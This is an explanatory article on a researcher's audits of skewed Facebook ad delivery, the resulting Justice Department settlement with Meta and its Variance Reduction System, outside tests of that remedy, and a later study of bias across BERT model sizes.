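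Ali and colleagues used regression to estimate the difference that each trait makes, such as age among people of the same gender, race and education. The share of ads that were problematic was 5.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones. It was 6.4 points lower for women, mostly because they saw fewer financial ads. That could be good or bad for them, since financial ads included savings accounts as well as high-interest loans. The share of ads that were clickbait was 1.3 points higher for Black participants.

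Opportunity ads made up a larger share of the ads Black participants saw, by 3.8 percentage points, according to the dissertation. This does not contradict the 2019 audit, because the category includes everything from jobs to for-profit universities, and Black participants could see more of these ads without seeing the ones for the best jobs.

### Who was responsible, the advertiser or Facebook?

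The researchers had not placed these ads, so they learned how each advertiser had chosen its audience from the "Why am I seeing this?" notice that Facebook attaches to its ads. The extension saved the data behind these notices. The researchers then used Facebook's ad-buying system to find how many people each choice of audience would reach. This worked for every type of audience except custom audiences.

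The more people an advertiser targets, the more choice Facebook has over who sees the ad. The median clickbait ad targeted 168 million people, compared with 118 million for neutral ads and 37 million for opportunity ads. Advertisers were partly responsible for what older people saw, because clickbait and deceptive advertisers included older users in their target audiences more often than neutral advertisers did.

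About a fifth of the ads used the default setting, which targets all US adults. Ali and colleagues repeated their analysis on these ads alone. Problematic ads still made up 7.7 percentage points more of what older participants saw, with clickbait accounting for 4.1 points of the difference. The advertisers' choice of audience cannot explain this gap, so it must have arisen during delivery.

The results for smaller groups are less convincing. Among ads with default targeting, the share that was deceptive was 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants, but the study had only 16 Hispanic participants, and this was one of 36 such estimates. The paper also concludes that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them, but the estimated gap was nearly the same with default targeting, 1.1 points instead of 1.3. It was no longer statistically significant because there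 were fewer ads to analyze, which is not evidence that the gap disappeared.

Even the result for age is weaker evidence about Facebook's algorithm than a paired experiment would be. The 2019 audit kept budgets and competition equal between ads, but in this study nobody outside Facebook knew the budgets. Older users may have seen more clickbait because Facebook predicted they would click on it, or because they were cheaper to reach, with fewer other advertisers wanting them. The researchers attribute the remaining skew purely to Facebook's optimization. If they mean its predictions of relevance, that claim is stronger than their data support.

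The participants also behaved differently from one another. Some may have clicked on more clickbait or changed their ad settings. Awareness of privacy settings didn't explain the differences, but the researchers could not see the settings themselves. The study also depended on Facebook's notices being complete. Earlier research had found that the notices left out some targeting criteria. Ali and colleagues found that the notices had since become more detailed, but any incomplete notice could still make a targeted ad look untargeted.

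In return, the study provided evidence about the ads people actually receive. The paired experiments could show precisely how Facebook treated an ad, but not how often people encountered a scam.

### The dissertation and its recommendations

Ali combined the 2019 audit and the two later studies in his dissertation, *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising*, which he completed in October 2023. Mislove chaired the committee. The other members were Sapiezynski, Saiph Savage and Christo Wilson of Northeastern, and Redmiles, who had moved to Georgetown University. Northeastern gave Ali its Outstanding Graduate Student in Research award for the impact of this work.

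Ali's thesis is that personalization "can have adverse effects for users in sensitive content domains", and that an algorithm audit can measure these effects without privileged access to the platform. The studies support the second claim well. On the first, they show that ad delivery was uneven in ways that could hurt people, but they did not measure whether anyone missed a job or lost money to a scam.

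Ali recommends that platforms restrict how problematic ads are optimized, as well as moderating them. Once a scam gets past Facebook's review, the delivery system directs it to the people most likely to respond, as it would any other ad. Facebook says it demotes clickbait, but Ali points out that a demoted post can still reach some users. He suggests an "optimization vacuum", in which platforms would not optimize who sees such content.

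Facebook could just remove any ad it knew was a scam. The proposal makes more sense for ads that are merely suspicious, and for legal ads that can harm particular people, such as gambling ads shown to someone with an addiction. Without optimization, these ads might reach just as many people, but the system would no longer target those most likely to respond.

Ali also wants users' stated values to constrain what the system optimizes. In support, he cites his own 2021 extended abstract, *Measuring and Mitigating Bias and Harm in Personalized Advertising*, from RecSys, a conference on recommender systems. Platforms would survey users about different kinds of ads and use the answers to decide how tightly to constrain each kind. He argues that researchers might otherwise build systems to meet a "contrived fairness goal" that users don't care about.

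In its simplest form, such a system would choose ads for a user as follows:

maximize p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ, while keeping the total of p for each restricted category at or below c

Here p is the share of the user's ad space that an ad receives, v is the value the system predicts from showing it, and c is the category's limit. The more users object to a category, the lower its c.

Suppose a platform earns 5 cents for showing a man a clickbait ad and 3 cents for showing him an ordinary one, and has only enough clickbait ads to fill 30 of every 100 spaces. Without a limit, the system would show him all 30, and the platform would earn $3.60. If clickbait were limited to 10 percent of his ads, it would earn $3.20. He would see 20 fewer clickbait ads, and the platform would lose 11 percent of its income from him.

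Ali acknowledged in his dissertation a tension between fair delivery, a useful service and the platform's revenue, but he did not estimate what his proposal would cost. A limit on financial ads could also hurt honest advertisers, since it would hold back ads for savings accounts along with those for payday loans, and some users would miss offers they wanted. A limit based on average opinion would also overrule people who like ads that most others dislike.

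The platform would also have to sort ads into categories before it could limit them. Ali's team chose not to use machine learning for this because spotting a deceptive ad took too much investigation. Facebook could hardly investigate every ad by hand, and each mistake would either let a scam through or penalize a legitimate business.

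## Legal action against Meta and the move to language models, 2019 to 2026

By the time Ali finished his dissertation in October 2023, Facebook's parent company, Meta, had changed how it delivered housing ads in the United States, under a settlement with the federal government. Ali writes in the dissertation that his work "identified behaviors that led" the Justice Department to charge Meta, but in the next sentence he calls the department's investigation independent. The official documents are more consistent with an independent investigation.

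The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed its complaint against Facebook on August 13, 2018 (HUD, 2019), a few weeks before Ali started at Northeastern. HUD charged the company with discrimination on March 28, 2019, six days before Ali and his colleagues released their 2019 audit paper.

HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* already distinguished ad targeting from ad delivery. HUD argued that an ad aimed at a broad audience would not reach one if Facebook's system considered some groups more likely to respond. It added that an advertiser who noticed this and targeted the missing group might still not reach it. HUD also quoted a Facebook help page explaining that the system would spend more of a budget on men if men were cheaper to reach. It cited no outside study of ad delivery and described no experiment like the one Ali's team had run.

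Others had made the argument before HUD. Romer-Friedman, an employment lawyer, told ProPublica that his side had been making "the same exact point" about the delivery algorithm for nearly a year in an age discrimination case.

### The 2022 lawsuit and settlement

Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, so HUD passed the case to the Justice Department, which sued on June 21, 2022. The complaint, *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), covered the targeting options, the look-alike tool and ad delivery. Facebook had agreed to restrict the first two in a March 2019 settlement with housing groups, but that settlement did not require it to change ad delivery.

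The department accused Facebook of intentional discrimination, alleging that it had knowingly given its algorithms data that revealed users' race, sex and other protected traits, or stood in for them. It also accused Facebook of disparate impact, meaning that the system put some groups at a disadvantage without a good enough business reason, whatever anyone intended. The department further argued that discrimination could outlast the tools that caused it. People whom advertisers had excluded from housing ads before 2019 could not click on those ads, so a system trained on past clicks would underestimate their interest.

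The department ran its own tests of ad delivery. It placed more than 150 ads for randomly selected homes in two neighboring towns in the New York area, one over 60 percent Black and the other over 90 percent white. The audience lived near the towns but not in them, and had equal numbers of Black and white users with similar incomes, ages and sex. Facebook showed the ads more than 80,000 times. It steered ads for homes in the mostly white town toward white users and ads for homes in the mostly Black town toward Black users.

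Matching the users by income addressed the objection that differences in what they could afford explained the result. The 2019 audit could not do this because its researchers knew the race and address of the voters on their lists but not what they could afford. The department also reported that further tests showed that an expressed interest in living in one of the towns did not explain the difference. It called the steering substantial but published no percentages, so the size of the effect can't be compared with the 2019 results.

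The department referred to outside research without naming the researchers. It wrote that housing ads picturing a Black family had been less likely to reach white users than otherwise identical ads picturing a white family. It probably meant research by Ali's team, because The Economist had reported such a result from the first version of the 2019 audit. The complaint also mentions an academic paper from December 2019 that tested the look-alike tool. That paper found that when an advertiser supplied a list of men, the version of the tool that was supposed to ignore gender still delivered the ad to an audience more than 95 percent male. It is separate from the audit of political ads that Ali and Sapiezynski released the same month.

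The 2019 audit therefore did not start the federal case, although it probably supplied supporting evidence. Ali also described the government's investigation as "in line with" his results, and that description is accurate.

The Justice Department and Meta announced a settlement on the day the department sued, so no court ruled on whether Facebook's ad delivery had broken the law. According to the department, Meta agreed to stop using the look-alike tool for housing ads and to build a system to reduce disparities by race, ethnicity and sex in how those ads were delivered. If the department had found the system inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the lawsuit would have gone ahead. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum and about what it earned from advertising every half minute in 2021.

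Ali also took the findings to officials himself. In his dissertation, he lists invitations to brief the Financial Services Committee of the US House of Representatives and to speak at PrivacyCon 2020, a conference run by the Federal Trade Commission. The work was also presented at the European Parliament, which was considering a law on the transparency of political advertising. Ali does not say who presented it or whether the presentation influenced the law.

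### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta called the new system the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Miranda Bogen, who had helped expose the problem as a co-author of the 2019 audit, was by then a policy manager at Meta. She wrote the company's public explanation of the system, *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023), and co-wrote its research paper on it, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2023).

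VRS starts when an advertiser labels an ad as being about housing, employment or credit. Meta first works out what the audience ought to look like. It takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days, then calculates what share of all those ad showings went to each group. People who use Facebook a lot therefore count for more than people who rarely open it. Once enough people have seen the ad, Meta calculates each group's share of that ad's showings and compares the two sets of figures:

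variance = ½ × (|E₁ − D₁| + |E₂ − D₂| + … + |Eₙ − Dₙ|)

Here E is a group's share of the eligible audience's showings, and D is its share of the showings of this ad. Meta does the calculation once for men and women, and once for Black, Hispanic, white and all other users. Suppose E is 30, 20, 40 and 10 percent for the four racial and ethnic groups, and D is 18, 17, 55 and 10 percent. The differences are 12, 3, 15 and 0 points, and half their total is 15. Meta would have to move 15 of every 100 showings from white users to Black and Hispanic users to remove the variance.

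Meta knows users' gender because they report it, but estimates their race from surnames and zip codes. It also adds random noise to the totals to avoid revealing anything about individuals.

VRS then tries to close the gap by changing the ad's bids. An ad's value in Facebook's auction is the bid multiplied by the estimated action rate, plus a quality score. Suppose Facebook bids $5 for a click on a landlord's ad and predicts a 2 percent chance that a particular user will click. The bid multiplied by that chance is 10 cents. If quality adds 1 cent, the ad is worth 11 cents and loses to a rival worth 12 cents. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the landlord's ad is worth 13 cents and wins. VRS can also lower the bid for a user from a group that has seen too much of the ad. It keeps measuring and adjusting while the ad runs.

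VRS receives a condensed summary of information about the user and the latest variance figures, but not the user's race or gender. Meta has trained it on past data to predict which adjustment will help. The summary must carry some information related to race and gender, or the adjustments could not work. In 2018, Speicher, Ali and colleagues had shown that an advertiser who wanted to discriminate could use innocuous data as a stand-in for race, and Meta was now relying on the same fact to reduce a disparity.

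VRS leaves Facebook's predictions in place and corrects the result regardless of its cause, so it can also offset the market effects that Ali's team found in 2019. It works less well for small ads because it has few chances to adjust.

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep variance by sex at or below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing ads shown more than 1,000 times, and variance by estimated race or ethnicity within the same limit for 81 percent of those ads. The consulting firm Guidehouse would check the results, and a court would oversee the settlement until June 27, 2026.

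### Outside tests of the remedy

Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays, recalculates the variance from figures that Meta supplies and does not run ads of its own. Aleksandra Korolova, another co-author of the 2019 audit, ran ads with Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen and John Heidemann for *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the first independent test of how VRS affects real ads. They credit Ali and Sapiezynski with developing the paired-ad method, which they adapted by running the same ad with and without VRS.

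Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads, so the researchers could not run one without VRS. Instead, they labeled other ads as housing so that VRS would apply to them. They used six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service, and ran 36 pairs for 24 hours with a budget of $20 per ad. As in 2019, they built their audiences from North Carolina's voter roll and inferred race from location.

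In all 18 pairs tested for variance by race, the variance was above 10 percent without VRS and below 10 percent with it. In 15 of those pairs, it was below 5 percent with VRS. Variance by gender changed less, because most of the ads had little to begin with.

The researchers did not know Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the ads that ran with VRS as their baseline. This is partly circular, because those ads will tend to be close to their own average. But the ads without VRS were much further from it, and the baseline could be explained by differences in how many Black and white voters Facebook had matched to accounts. The conclusion that VRS reduces racial skew in housing ads seems sound, though the exact figures are less reliable.

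On average, ads with VRS reached 9.8 percent fewer people and cost 12 percent more per thousand people reached. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. Imana and colleagues call this "leveling down", meaning that the groups become more equal but nobody gains. Because the two copies ran on separate audiences, some of the difference in a single pair could come from other advertisers' bids. The researchers repeated each comparison on three audiences to reduce this problem.

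They also found gaps in the settlement. It counts showings instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have no variance by gender. It also counts every ad equally, whatever its size. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of showings. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet its main target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. The researchers had no evidence that Meta was doing this, but Guidehouse was not required to check.

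VRS appeared to do little for job ads, where the 2019 audit had found its most extreme skews. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads without publishing any targets. When the researchers labeled the hair product ad as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its showings went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the share was 55 to 60 percent, not far from the 60 to 65 percent without VRS. This is weak evidence about job ads in general, because the test used a single ad on three audiences and the ad was not really for a job. The result is consistent with Mislove's 2022 comment to Northeastern University that social media companies "have a poor track record of self-regulating".

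The researchers also tried dividing up an ad's budget in place of VRS, and this reached more people in every group at a lower cost. Ebadolahi (2025) based *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and regulators, on their study. She wrote it for Upturn, the nonprofit that had worked on the 2019 audit. She called for platforms to raise advertisers' costs as little as possible, if at all, and, much as Ali had proposed in his dissertation, to consider which ads users want to see. She also pointed out that VRS does not address disability or national origin, although the lawsuit had covered both.

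The scheduled end of court oversight has passed. Unless the parties extended the oversight, Meta no longer has to prove to a court that it is meeting the targets, even for housing ads. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but anyone who thinks Meta is violating it would need to bring a new case.

### From advertising to language models

Ali began working on other kinds of AI while he was still a doctoral student. As an intern at Intel from August to November 2021, he built tools that automatically produced model cards, short documents describing a model's purpose and performance. He also made notebooks showing how much each piece of input contributed to a model's prediction. From May to August 2022 he measured bias in language models at Oracle Labs in Massachusetts. In the summer of 2023 he taught a course on the foundations of cybersecurity at Northeastern.

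He joined the university's Institute for Experiential AI as a postdoctoral researcher in October 2023. On his homepage, Ali writes that he works with the institute's Responsible AI team and spends "a lot of time thinking about safety and evaluations for LLMs" (large language models). A copy saved in January 2026 still lists this post, but the page may be out of date, since its list of publications stops at August 2023 and omits the paper that resulted from his time at Oracle.

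*Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (Ali, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a language model becomes more biased as it gets larger. Ali wrote it with his three supervisors at Oracle (Swetasudha Panda, Qinlan Shen and Michael Wick) and their colleague Ari Kobren. A larger model might be more biased because it fits its training text more closely, prejudices included, or less biased if it relies less on crude shortcuts, such as treating any mention of a minority as a sign of abuse.

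In his audits of Facebook, Ali could see only the system's output. In this study, he and his colleagues trained the models themselves and could inspect their probabilities directly. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in words missing from a text, in four sizes with 11, 29, 42 and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on English Wikipedia, on a large collection of web pages, and on both in alternation, for twelve models in all. These were small even then, when leading models with public weights had tens of billions of parameters.

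The first test measured how strongly a model linked each of 28 occupations to a gender. It used sentences like "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse":

bias = log(p₁ ÷ π₁) − log(p₀ ÷ π₀)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to "she" when the sentence names the job, and π₁ is the probability when the job is hidden. The other two terms are the corresponding probabilities for "he". Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.3 and "he" 0.6 when the job is hidden, and 0.6 and 0.2 when the job is nursing. The probability of "she" has doubled and that of "he" has fallen to a third, so the bias is log 2 + log 3, or about 1.8. A value of 0 would mean that naming the job did not favor either pronoun. Dividing by π keeps a model's general tendency toward "he" from counting as a stereotype about nurses.

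For the second test, the researchers had the models complete sentences about roughly 50 groups, such as Muslim, elderly or gay people, and used another program to score how negative the most likely words were.

Larger models produced more negative completions about these groups regardless of their training text, and those trained on web pages were the worst. Gender stereotypes grew slightly with size in the models trained on Wikipedia but seemed to shrink in those trained on web pages.

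The likely explanation was in the training texts. The web pages were more negative than Wikipedia about nearly all the groups. Wikipedia linked "professor" more strongly to masculine pronouns and "model" more strongly to feminine ones, though for most occupations the two sources did not differ significantly.

The researchers then gave each model further training to detect toxic comments, and measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless ones:

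false positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN)

FP is the number of harmless sentences about a group that the model flags, and TN is the number it does not flag. If it flags 10 of 200 harmless sentences about Muslims, the false positive rate is 5 percent. Someone who used such a model to moderate a website would silence people who had written nothing harmful.

The larger models produced fewer false positives overall, and the rates varied less between groups, regardless of the text they were pretrained on. Ali and colleagues suggested that larger models learn the task itself better, so they depend less on shortcuts. Because false positives are errors, their rate also tends to fall as a model becomes more accurate, even if its underlying associations have not improved. The paper did not test these explanations separately.

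Larger models did not solve the problem for every group. Even the largest wrongly flagged sentences containing "gay", "queer" or "homosexual" unusually often. The researchers suspected that these words appeared too often in the toxic examples used for further training, an imbalance that a larger model cannot correct by itself.

The improvement may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers took both the training and the test sentences from one existing dataset of sentences built from templates, and real comments are more varied. They trained only one model, briefly, for each combination of size and text, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

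Ali and colleagues did not claim that their results applied to chatbots, which generate text one word after another instead of filling in gaps. For chatbot-style models, they cited BIG-bench, a 2022 benchmark project, which found that bias usually increased with model size when a question was ambiguous but could decrease when the question was clear.
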